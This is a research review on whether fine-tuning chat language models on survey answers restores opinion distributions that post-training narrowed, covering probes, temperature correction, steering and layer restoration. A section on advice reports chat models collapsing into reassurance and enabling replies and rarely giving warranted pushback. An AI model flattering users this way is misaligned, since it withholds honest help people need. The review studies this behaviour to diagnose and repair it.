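Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) provide the most detailed record of how quickly a model learns individual facts in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, the codes for 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities. For example, the code for ataxia (poor coordination) is HP:0001251. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times at a temperature of 1 and classed the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when its most likely answer for each code first became correct.

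Codes with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and the others took 11.4. Among codes with latent knowledge, those the model had given correctly in at least 10% of attempts took 1.0 epoch, compared with 3.4 for the rest. Some of the difference could be because common codes are easier to learn. But latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of speed after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appeared in the biomedical literature and in curated annotations. Codes with latent knowledge were still about 2.7 times as likely to become correct at any given point in training (2.6 in the abstract).

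Much of this would not have been visible in the final results. By the end of training, the model had learned 98% of the codes with latent knowledge and 70% of those without it, according to the main results (the discussion gives 100% and 60%). It had learned many codes that it could not produce before. A researcher who saw only the final score for one of these codes could not have told whether the model had latent knowledge of it before training.

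The researchers also tested whether training on some facts brings out others. They trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and checked 379 others that it had originally got wrong. The model gave only 22 of these (5.8%) correctly at any point, and they were concentrated among the roughly 40 for which it had latent knowledge. Training also made the model worse on some codes. Of 43 that it had given correctly at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point, and most of these were not in the training set. If opinions behaved the same way, a fine-tune on some topics could restore a few suppressed distributions on other topics and disturb some that had been intact.

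This test for latent knowledge doesn't transfer directly to opinions. A model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit code by luck, so one right answer in 50 attempts is evidence that it knows the code. But almost any model gives every answer to a four-option question at least once in 50 attempts. A better test would sort survey questions by how close the base model's distribution of answers is to the survey's. If the chat model learned the closer matches faster than the others, starting from a similar loss, the base model's opinions would be the most likely reason.

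### Removing the chat model's misleading head start

Overconfidence is the biggest problem for any comparison between chat and base models. On the trust question, if people's answers match the base model, the chat model's loss is 3.10 bits and the lowest possible loss is 1.85. Raising the temperature to about 11 changes the chat model's answers from 5, 85, 5 and 5% to roughly 23, 30, 23 and 23%, which lowers the loss to 1.99 bits. Changing this one parameter removes 88% of the excess loss, and the resulting distribution is nearly flat. Real gaps can be larger. In Sorensen and colleagues' survey results, the gap between the chat and base versions of Gemma-3-12B is 3.75 bits (2.6 nats).

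An overconfident model also learns faster at first because its errors are larger. When a model trains on an answer, the gradient on each logit is proportional to the difference between the probability the model gave and the target. A chat model that gave 1% to the observed answer therefore gets a larger gradient than a base model that gave it 30%, and its loss falls steeply whether or not it has any suppressed opinions to recover.

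To correct for overconfidence, the researcher fits one temperature for each model before measuring EDL, using questions that appear in neither the training data nor the test. Suppose this reduces the chat model's starting loss in the invented run from 5.0 to 2.1 bits, and its losses during training are then 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9. They add up to 15.3 bits, so the EDL is 0.9 bits instead of 5.6. Most of what looked like fast relearning was a correction of overconfidence. Only the remaining 0.3-bit difference between the chat and base models could reflect suppressed opinions, and detecting a difference that small would take many more than eight answers.

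Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature T also divides the gradient on them by T. A chat model at a temperature of 4 may therefore learn more slowly than its base model at 1 simply because its updates are smaller. Fine-tuning both models at several learning rates would show whether this matters.

The comparison also needs a separate correction for answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or normalising the outputs. For a four-option question, this means rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one and calculating the loss from those, so that the base model isn't penalised for the probability it gives to invalid text. Training both models briefly before the comparison, on questions that have one correct answer and the same layout as the survey, would also help. This can make the models more confident, as it seems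 to have done in Sorensen and colleagues' experiment, so the temperature should be fitted afterwards.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two training runs that reach the same final loss, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. The slower run has higher losses along the way, and so a higher EDL, although it learned the same thing from the same data. A comparison should therefore use the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size, example order and LoRA rank for both models. Even then, these settings may suit the chat model better than the base model. If changing the learning rate changes which model has the higher EDL, the difference in EDL is weak evidence about opinions.

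### A target that pretraining could not have taught

Even after these corrections, a chat model might learn quickly because it has suppressed opinions or because the survey is easy to learn. A counterfactual target can separate these explanations. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the chat model on real survey shares and another on data that swaps the two groups' shares on every question. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy, the counterfactual data gives 40% for group A and 70% for group B. Both datasets have the same format, spread of answers and consistency across questions, so a model should learn both equally quickly if it has no information about the groups or only needs to spread its answers more evenly across the options.

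Faster learning from the real shares would show that the model already contained information about who holds which opinion. The base model needs the same pair of runs. If both models learn the real shares faster, the chat model has probably kept this information from pretraining. If only the base model does, post-training has erased the information or made it too hard to recover with a small fine-tune, and the chat model must learn it from the survey. If neither does, the base model may never have learned it in pretraining, in which case the fine-tune had nothing to restore.

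One weakness of this design is that a model with accurate information about both groups could learn the swap as a single rule, which takes few examples. Using more groups reduces this problem. A random reassignment of the 46 country names in Cao and colleagues' training set is one of about 10⁵⁸ possibilities, so identifying it takes up to 192 bits. The groups must also differ enough for the swap to matter. In Cao and colleagues' data, the chat model kept most of its gain even when the prompt named the wrong country, so a swap would work better on questions where the groups differ widely.

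The losses before training also need checking. If the chat model already predicts the real shares better than the swapped ones, post-training has left some of its information accessible. Only an advantage that appears or grows during the first few examples is evidence of hidden information. Even then, the chat model might be drawing on what it can state about public opinion rather than on the base model's distribution. Training a third copy on the base model's own answers would help distinguish these sources. If the fine-tune restores the base model's distribution, the chat model should learn those answers faster than an equally varied set that matches neither the base model nor the public.

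None of the studies discussed here has made this comparison on opinions. The tasks listed for *Bits That Count* don't include opinion questions, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi studied facts with one right answer. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned base and chat models on the same survey answers, as did the SubPOP researchers, so suitable data and models exist. To test relearning with such an experiment, a researcher would need to fit the temperatures, record each loss during the first pass, and repeat the training with the groups swapped.

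## What the model holds internally before and after the fine-tune

If a fine-tune restores a range of opinions, that range should already be in the chat model before the fine-tune. Researchers can look for it by asking the chat model what people think, reading its internal activations, or putting parts of the base model back into it.

### Asking the chat model for the percentages

The simplest check is to ask a chat model what share of a group would choose each answer, then have it answer on the group's behalf many times and compare the stated shares with the shares among its answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early version of this check on five chat models in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people want to read. The table gives the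 average total variation distance from people's real answers for three of the models. Assigning every answer an equal share gave a distance of 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

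All five models were most accurate when they stated percentages. Their error was 9 to 44% higher when they wrote out 30 answers in a row. Some of that excess is unavoidable, since 30 answers drawn at random from the real distribution would still be off by 0.115. In half of the conditions, the prompt also helped the models state percentages by including the group's real answers to five similar questions.

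The last column matters most for the flattening explanation. For GPT-4, adjusting the temperature closed 86% of the gap between the letter probabilities and the stated percentages, so most of that gap was overconfidence. For Llama-3-70B, it closed only about 10%. Two chat models can therefore show the same gap for different reasons, and a fine-tune would need to change different things in each.

Meister and colleagues also ran a test that required no outside knowledge. They told each model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters were far from the stated chance. The models came much closer when they gave percentages or wrote sequences of 30 flips. A plausible reason the sequences were closer is that a model writing one can use its earlier answers to balance later ones, which it can't do in separate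 runs. The personas in Jang and colleagues' study gave each answer in a separate run, so they couldn't balance their answers either.

Training can teach a model to sample answers in the right proportions without giving it any information about opinions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models on prompts that listed the answer options and the target probability of each to three decimal places. This reduced the excess error on international survey questions by 86 to 92%. Because the prompts supplied the probabilities, the models learned only how to sample from them. A fine-tune on survey answers could teach the same skill, and so make the chat model's answers match percentages it could already state.

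A model can also reproduce the distribution of human answers better than it describes it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with people on behavioural science tasks, most general-purpose models described the human distribution more accurately than they reproduced it, but models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for the distribution. Fine-tuning on human choices may therefore improve a model's answers without improving its descriptions, or may damage its ability to describe anything. This is another reason to record the stated percentages before the fine-tune.

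Stated percentages can't settle whether a fine-tune restored the base model's spread of answers. Base models are also worse at stating them, as Grief-Albert and colleagues found with Olmo, so it is better to compare what the base and fine-tuned models contain without asking either one.

### Moving a probe from the base model to the chat model

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers produces an activation for every token, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small model that predicts some piece of information from these lists. For a survey question, let hᵢ be the activation at the end of answer option i. A simple linear probe then predicts the probability of that option as

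p̂ᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ)

where w is a list of 4,096 weights and w·hᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries. To test for restoration, a researcher would:

1. run the base model on several hundred survey questions, recording its activations at one layer and its distribution of answers;
2. fit w so that the probe's predictions match those distributions;
3. check the probe on questions that it was not fitted to;
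4. apply the same w, unchanged, to the chat model's and the fine-tuned model's activations on those new questions.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses this design for a different purpose. It applies probes trained on base models to their instruction-tuned versions to look for information those versions decline to give.

The third step is essential because a thousand four-option questions supply only 3,000 free numbers, fewer than the 4,096 in w, so the probe could fit the training questions almost perfectly even if the activations contained no information about opinion. All three models should also read the same text. If only the chat model's prompt contains the usual markers around a user's message, the probe may fail because of them.

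A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads. A model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix to score every token, and this operation is itself a linear probe. A probe near the end of the chat model will therefore tend to recover the answer the model is about to give. A suppressed distribution of opinions is more likely to remain in the middle layers.

The three explanations make different predictions:

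| Explanation | Before the fine-tune | After the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | The probe recovers the base model's distribution from the chat model, although the chat model's answers don't show it | The answers move to the distribution that the probe had already found |
| New learning | A probe fitted to the survey's shares does poorly on both the base and the chat model | The same kind of probe does well, and the answers follow the survey where it differs from the base model |
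| Flattening | The probe may or may not work on the chat model | The answers move no closer to the probe's prediction than a single temperature would bring them |

A failure on the chat model is harder to interpret than a success. Post-training may have erased the distribution, or it may have been so one-sided that the model no longer recognises the other view. Or the information may remain along directions that w doesn't pick up. Fitting a second probe to the chat model's own activations would help distinguish these cases. But the second probe is weaker evidence than the first, because it is trained on the base model's answers and could supply some of the missing information itself.

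### Advice that narrowed to reassurance

The closest published work to this test concerns personal advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to people's problems into five approaches:

- support that respects the person's own judgement;
- constructive challenge;
- neutral, practical help;
- enabling, which comforts people without helping them to think or choose for themselves;
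- cynicism, which criticises without offering a way forward.

A language model judge classed 46% of well-received human replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit as supportive. For replies from three leading chat models, it classed between 91% and 99.8% as supportive.

Across 1,652 situations, supportive replies made up 26.9% of the base Olmo-3-7B model's output, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final Instruct model. All three judges found an increase, but only one found that the variety of approaches had fallen, so the shift towards reassurance is better established than the loss of range.

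Fine-tuning Instruct to imitate human replies widened its range. The effective number of approaches (the exponential of the entropy) is 1 when every reply takes the same approach and 5 when all five are equally common. It rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40 in three versions of the training, compared with 4.08 for the human replies. Judged by diversity alone, this would look like a full recovery.

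But the content of the replies had become worse. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57 to 68% of the imitation models' replies were cynical. When the human reply was supportive, 27 to 31% of theirs were enabling, compared with 12.5% of Instruct's. In a blind study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above Instruct only about a quarter of the time, both on what the recipient would want to hear and on what would help in the longer term.

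The cynicism may have come from the fine-tuning data, because some of the Reddit replies were cynical. It may also have come from pretraining, since base models learn from a great deal of online argument. Comparing the imitation models with the base model in each situation would help show whether the fine-tune taught the cynicism or restored it.

The researchers then tested whether Instruct already had the information to choose a better approach. They used a probe that reads the activation in a middle layer at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the situation calls for support, challenge or practical help. They took the correct answer from the human reply, counting an enabling reply as support and a cynical one as challenge. They scored both the probe and the model's replies by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the three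 kinds of situation. Guessing would score 33%.

A separate probe predicted whether the person's account called for pushback. The last column shows how often the model pushed back without contempt when the probe predicted that pushback was called for.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Reply accuracy | Pushback when the probe called for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 65.4% | 30.8% | 19% |
| Imitation of human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% | 63% |
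| Trained on selected model-written replies | 63.6% | 34.9% | 50% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 44.9% | 61% |

To train the last two models, Kumar and colleagues had Instruct write six replies to each situation, three of them with guidance based on the human reply, and kept the one whose approach was closest to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of the advice. These models used the probed information much more than Instruct did, but the information was no easier to read from their activations. We would expect this if training had mostly taught the models to use existing information in their replies.

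Scoring partly explains the gap between the probe and the replies. The probe has only three possible answers, but a reply can also be enabling or cynical, which always counts as wrong. Instruct often gives enabling replies, which helps explain why its replies matched only 32% of the situations that called for support, while the probe identified 64%. For situations that called for challenge, the replies matched 5% and the probe identified 75%, a gap too large for scoring alone to explain. There was almost no gap for practical help.

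Sampling more replies gives a rough idea of how easily the model could produce the missing behaviour. In six attempts per situation, Instruct produced at least one constructive challenge in 7.9% of the situations that called for one. Guidance from the human reply raised this to between 21.7 and 23.1% on a smaller matched set. In Li and Liu's terms, the later training looks like tail reweighting, at least for situations where the model sometimes succeeded unaided.

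### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The usual test is to change the activation and see whether the output changes with it. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector d to the activation while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. If d has the same effect in every situation, it works much like subtracting one tilt from the answers to every question.

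Kumar and colleagues built a vector for constructive pushback by comparing replies that contained it with replies that didn't. Adding the vector at one layer of Instruct, at three increasing strengths, raised warranted pushback from 16% to 23%, 28% and 39%, and unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%. The model trained on selected replies reached 43% warranted and 4% unwarranted, so the vector at its strongest produced about 85% of that model's gain in warranted pushback. Some of the test situations were also used to define the vector, but the result was similar on the other half of the data, at 38% warranted and 7% unwarranted.

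This gives some support to the view that a low-rank change can bring back a suppressed behaviour, since adding the same vector everywhere is about as simple as a correction can be. But the vector was built partly from the fine-tuned models' replies, so it may carry something those models learned. The experiment doesn't show that Instruct alone would have been enough to find it.

Steering along other directions had less effect. Steering Instruct away from sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user, raised warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. Steering an imitation model from cynicism towards constructive challenge failed. The share of constructive replies fell from 13% to 10%, the share of cynical ones rose from 33% to 37%, and judged quality also fell. So steering along one direction was not enough to repair whatever the imitation training had changed.

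Kumar and colleagues gave identical text to Instruct and the model fine-tuned on selected replies, and measured the average difference between their activations. They also measured how Instruct's activations changed when its prompt described the approach the human had taken. The two changes pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.39. The same comparison gave 0.00 for a model trained only by reinforcement learning on quality. Training on selected replies may therefore have produced some of the same internal change as an instruction in the prompt. The researchers did not test whether this shared part of the change caused the better replies.

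They also did not probe the base model or apply a probe from one version of the model to another. The results suggest that Instruct had information it wasn't using, but not that the information dates from pretraining.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe on Instruct's input, before any layer had processed it, scored 59.9% on the three-way choice of approach. A probe on the middle layer scored 65.4%, only 5.5 percentage points higher. Most of that accuracy was therefore available from the words of the post, and a probe with 1,652 labelled examples could learn which words go with which kind of reply.

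The same problem affects other work on the gap between the information models hold internally and the answers they give. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted one probe to the correct answers and another to the model's own answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the first probe was more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7B's own answers by 21.3 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6. On tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the difference ranged from −0.6 to +3.4 points.

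The researchers argue that the models contain the correct answer but output a different one, for example because of a tendency to give definite replies. A test of social bias seems to support this. "Undetermined" was the correct answer to about half of its questions, but Llama chose it only 13 to 27% of the time, compared with 38 to 51% for the probe. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same test, so it could have learned that "undetermined" is often correct. That would also explain why probes helped so little on tests of knowledge, where the correct answers share no such pattern.

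When Park and colleagues shifted the model's activations so that its choice followed the first probe, accuracy improved. The directions they found also partly carried over to other tasks that need similar skills. These results make it less likely that the probe had learned only patterns specific to one test, though the shift also brings what the probe learned from the labels into the model.

In surveys, a probe could learn that few people choose extreme options or that most people approve of honesty. It would then predict the public's answers fairly well from any model that represents the wording of the question, including one with no opinion distribution to restore. Three controls would make the result more convincing:

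- A probe on the input alone, or on a much smaller language model, shows how much the wording gives away. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence about the model.
- A control task gives each training question the answer distribution of another question chosen at random. If the probe fits these as well as the real ones, its fit on the training questions means nothing. Kumar and colleagues did not include a control of this kind.
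- A probe for the difference between two groups' answers can't succeed by learning which options are popular with everyone, which seems to be most of what Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned.

### A survey model that leaves the language model unchanged

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) in effect built a very large probe. They used answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They feed each question to a frozen chat model, Alpaca-7B, and a trained layer compresses its activation into 50 numbers. The survey model also learns 50 numbers for each respondent and 50 for each survey year. A small network combines the three lists to predict whether that person would agree.

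In a preliminary comparison, letting a LoRA correction change Alpaca as well barely changed the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen "agree" higher than a randomly chosen "disagree". This suggests but does not prove that the chat model already contained everything the fine-tune could have taught it.

The parts added around the frozen language model weaken that conclusion, because they could store the survey answers without any help from it. The 50 numbers trained for each respondent alone add up to 3.4 million parameters, not far below the 4.2 million in a typical rank-8 LoRA correction. When predicting some people's missing answers to a question that others had answered, the full model had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.856 for a standard method that doesn't use the question's text.

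With Alpaca, the AUC fell to 0.701 on questions the survey model had never seen, a harder test because the language model has to contribute more. It was 0.661 with GPT-J, another language model of about the same size, and 0.573 with the much smaller RoBERTa, so the larger models' activations contain something useful about opinions. But only 17.5% of the predicted shares were within five percentage points of the real ones, compared with 91.9% when the survey model had seen other people's answers. By this measure, Alpaca contains rough information about what people think, but not an opinion distribution accurate enough to replace a survey.

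*Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) reports that, for Mistral-7B on one dataset, higher LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning were not reliably better than rank 8 at predicting people's answers. The paper's own method learns a map from a language model's activations to a separate model of who chose which answer. The activations helped, but accuracy improved with more survey examples to fit the map, so part of the information still had to come from the survey.

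Neither study compares a base model with its chat version. Kim and Lee's design could make that comparison directly, because Alpaca is an instruction-tuned version of the base model LLaMA. If answers to the unseen questions were easier to predict from LLaMA's activations than from Alpaca's, instruction tuning would have made information about opinions harder to read. If they were equally easy to predict from both, Alpaca would have kept whatever information LLaMA had, and any narrowing of Alpaca's answers would have to come from how it uses that information.

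### Putting pretrained layers back

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace a block of consecutive layers in a chat model with the same layers from its base version. They use no probes or survey data. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, involves no training, so the chat model can't learn a new distribution from examples.

To choose the block, they try every possible one and ask each resulting hybrid model for random digits or letters within a stated range. They score each hybrid on validity, the total probability it gives to permitted answers, and diversity, the entropy of its probabilities over those answers. They keep the most diverse hybrid whose validity is at least 90% of the chat model's. The search took half an hour to an hour on one A100 chip.

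The chosen blocks covered 6 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 11 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Across creative writing, open questions with many valid answers, and mathematics problems that the chat model had failed, the hybrids' outputs were consistently more diverse and still high in quality. On the random-character task, none of the original chat models had the best available trade-off between diversity and validity, so they had lost some diversity without gaining validity.

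This is the clearest evidence that a range lost in post-training can come back without new data, but it doesn't show that the same distribution came back. Layers that weren't trained together may fit together poorly and make the model less certain, which would also raise diversity. The selection task can't detect this, because a perfectly flat distribution is the ideal result when a model is asked for a random digit. A control could add random noise to the same layers until validity fell as much as it did in the hybrid. If the hybrid's survey answers matched the base model's more closely than the noisy model's did, flattening could not explain the result.

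The small number of layers is also weaker evidence than it seems that a low-rank fine-tune could reverse the narrowing. Six layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain about 1.3 billion parameters, and the method restores all of them. The change that narrowed the model may be concentrated in the middle of the network and still be far too complex for a rank-8 correction to undo.

### Comparing the adapter with the change that post-training made

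Researchers can test that directly on any open model whose base version is available. For each weight matrix, let D = W_base − W_chat, the change that would undo post-training, and let Δ = BA be the change that the fine-tune learned, often called the adapter. Their similarity is

cos(Δ, D) = Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢⱼDᵢⱼ / (‖Δ‖ ‖D‖)

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of D's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the adapter is a scaled-down reversal of post-training.

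A low-rank adapter usually can't reach a similarity near 1 with D, so the raw number is misleading. For a rank-r adapter, the maximum is the square root of the fraction of D's squared size that lies in D's r strongest directions. If the eight strongest directions account for 4% of D's squared size, a rank-8 adapter can reach at most 0.2. Two unrelated random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002. In this example, a similarity of 0.1 would be half the maximum and hundreds of times what chance would typically give.

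Learning to reply with a single letter may itself undo some post-training. The same calculation should therefore include one adapter trained on questions with one correct answer and another trained to give every option equal probability. Only similarity beyond that of these two adapters would be evidence that the survey-trained adapter reversed the change in opinions. Bach and colleagues' modest result for the last layer had no such comparison with opinion data.

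Different weights can produce the same answers, so making the same comparison on activations is also useful. For each question, the researcher subtracts the chat model's activations from the base model's and from the fine-tuned model's, then checks whether the two differences point in the same direction. Another option is to learn one dictionary of features from the activations of all three models, then look for features that respond to survey questions in the base model, respond weakly in the chat model and recover after the fine-tune.

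Two interventions would show whether any similarity matters. The first adds a rank-8 correction, built from D's eight strongest directions, to the chat model without any training. If this restored the base model's answers, a small correction would be enough in principle, and a LoRA fine-tune might have found a similar one. The second removes the part of a trained adapter that points along D. At a similarity of 0.1, this part is only 1% of the adapter's squared size, so removing an equally large part in a random direction should make almost no difference. If removing the part along D took away much of the gain and moved the answers back towards the chat model's, the fine-tune would have worked by reversing post-training.

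## Whether the gain reaches topics left out of training

Comparing weights or activations requires access to a model's internals, but a researcher can also look for restoration in the answers alone by testing the fine-tuned model on a held-out topic, one absent from the fine-tuning data. Suppose a chat model is fine-tuned on survey answers about taxes and health care, and its answers about guns then move closer to the public's. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about guns, so it seems the model must already have had those opinions. Neural network researchers have long used this argument, and their work also shows where it can go wrong.

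### Relearning some associations revives others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings to produce the second string of each pair when given the first. They then taught it five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. In the early stages of retraining, the network improved almost as much on the pairs they left out as on the pairs they included, even when they included only 10.

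Because the pairs were random, the network couldn't have inferred the ones left out of retraining from the others. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network stores each association across many connections, and each connection helps to store many associations. Retraining on a few old associations therefore pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values, which revives the rest. They liken this to correcting blurred photographs from a camera that a colleague has moved and refocused. Comparing one of them with an old, sharp photograph of the same scene gives a correction that sharpens all the others. A fine-tune that restored opinions on untrained topics would work in much the same way.

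The size of the effect has been calculated for a simpler network, with one layer of weights damaged by random noise. Retraining this network on one association improves another, on average, by a quarter as much as retraining on that other association directly. If the direct gain is 1 unit, retraining on 50 of 100 associations improves each one left out by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units and each retrained one by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units. The ones left out therefore improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones, though the transfer fades as retraining continues.

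The figure of a quarter depends on the inputs being made up of 0s and 1s. Such inputs overlap, so damage to the weights shifts every output by a common amount, plus an amount specific to each input. Retraining on any of the associations reduces the common shift, which makes up half of the expected squared error. There is no common shift when inputs are negative as often as positive, and Hinton and Plaut found that transfer between two associations then shrinks as the network grows. The common shift in this network corresponds to a tilt that post-training applied to every topic.

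Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that linear networks recover in this way even without a common shift. A network with n weights learns two sets of associations, random noise damages the weights, and the network then relearns only one set, containing n₂ associations. On average, it regains a fraction n₂/n of what it had lost on the other set, so a network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations regains half.

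This formula suggests that chance overlap in the weights explains very little in a language model. With 7 billion weights and 70,000 relearned opinion distributions, n₂/n is about 0.00001. A linear network is only a rough guide, but a large gain on held-out topics most likely comes from something the topics share. It could be a tilt from post-training, but it could also be overconfidence or a rule the model learned from the new data. Stone and Jupp separate free-lunch learning from ordinary generalisation, where training on some items helps with others because the items are related, as survey questions are in many ways.

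The recovery also depends on how the network forgot. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), the same two researchers shrank all the weights towards zero instead of adding random noise, and relearning one set then made performance on the other set worse on average. Shrinking the weights leaves each output short of its own target. These shortfalls are unrelated, so correcting some only adds noise to the rest. Post-training changes the weights in neither of these ways, so these proofs don't show whether its effects would be easy to reverse. They do support the earlier argument that a correction learned on some topics can harm others if post-training shifted each topic differently.

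Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that training a network on a new, unrelated set of associations can improve its imperfect recall of old ones, and that this holds for most such sets. Stone and Jupp proved that the expected recovery is smaller after learning a new set than after relearning an old one, so the new set is a suitable control. For opinions, the control would be a second copy of the chat model, trained on the same questions but with each question's answer shares taken from another question chosen at random. Only the gain beyond what this copy shows would support restoration, and even that could come from rules about public opinion.

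### What SubPOP found

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a fine-tune on American opinion generalises. The training part of its dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 multiple-choice questions from 53 Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education, income, party and religion. Each prompt described a person's group through a survey question the person had already answered, followed by the question whose answers the model had to predict. Training used LoRA at rank 8 and minimised the forward KL divergence from the group's real answers to the model's probabilities. This loss heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to an answer that many people choose, so it pushes the model to cover the whole range of answers.

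The researchers tested the models on OpinionQA, which has about 500 contentious questions from 14 other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. For four base models, the table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers. Assigning equal probability to every option would give a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. Resampling the human respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, which is about as close as any prediction could get.

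| Base model | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | GSS before | GSS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

These are large gains on questions outside the training data, and the GSS questions also came from a different survey organisation. But the models had not been through post-training, so they had no lost range to restore. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's answers were hardly any closer to people's than equal probabilities for every option would be. It may have contained more information than its letter probabilities showed, but a prompt with five similar questions and the group's real answers to them didn't reveal it. Llama-2-7B scored 0.186 with that prompt, although the prompt also required an awkward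 output format.

Learning the format seems to explain little of the improvement. Suh and colleagues' Llama-2-7B scored 0.163 on OpinionQA (lower is better) when trained to predict only each group's most popular answer, and 0.106 when trained on the full distributions. But training on single answers also encourages overconfidence, which may have hidden some of the benefit of learning the format.

The gains extended to groups that were not in the training data. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and the resampled humans' score the fine-tune closed. For Llama-2-7B, it closed an average of 46.7% for the 22 training groups and 43.1% for the others. The training data had no age groups, yet the average for four age groups was 44.7%. The smallest gain was 27.5%, for people whose race was recorded as "other".

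The fine-tuned model also responded better to the group named in the prompt. People's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The original model didn't show this pattern, but the fine-tuned model reproduced it across six levels of education after training on only two of them. So the fine-tune improved steerability, either by teaching the model how group labels relate to opinions or by getting it to use what it had learned in pretraining. Age best supports the second explanation, but even then the model could have learned from the survey data how liberals answer and applied that to young people.

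More training data kept improving the results, with diminishing returns. A random quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07 on OpinionQA. The continued improvement suggests that the models were learning from the surveys. But the smallest subset already had more than 17,000 distributions, so the experiment doesn't cover the first few hundred examples, where a quick restoration or flattening would show up.

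### The chat model's gain

The most relevant result for restoration is in an appendix, where Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

| Llama-2-7B | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | GSS before | GSS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

The chat model started out putting most of its probability on a single letter, such as A. Giving every answer equal probability would have cut its distance on OpinionQA from 0.308 to 0.178, about two-thirds of the gain. Returning to the base model's original answers would have cut it to 0.173, almost the same amount, so the score doesn't show whether fine-tuning flattened the chat model's answers or restored the base model's. The last third of the gain brought the distance well below the base model's original level, so it needs another explanation, such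 as learning from the survey data.

On the GSS, giving every answer equal probability would produce about three-quarters of the gain, and the chat model still scored 0.027 worse than the fine-tuned base model. If fine-tuning had removed the same tilt from every question, the two models should have scored equally well on both surveys. The difference suggests that some of the repair was specific to Pew's questions, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

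### Other things that carry over to new topics

A fine-tune can teach rules that apply to topics it never covered. Many of SubPOP's prompts list "Refused" as an option, and in the paper's examples only about 1% of people chose it. A model that learned to give this option almost no probability would get closer to people's answers on any topic. It could also learn that most people avoid the extreme options, or that Republicans tend to want less regulation than Democrats. The model could learn any of these rules without having had a suppressed opinion on the new topic.

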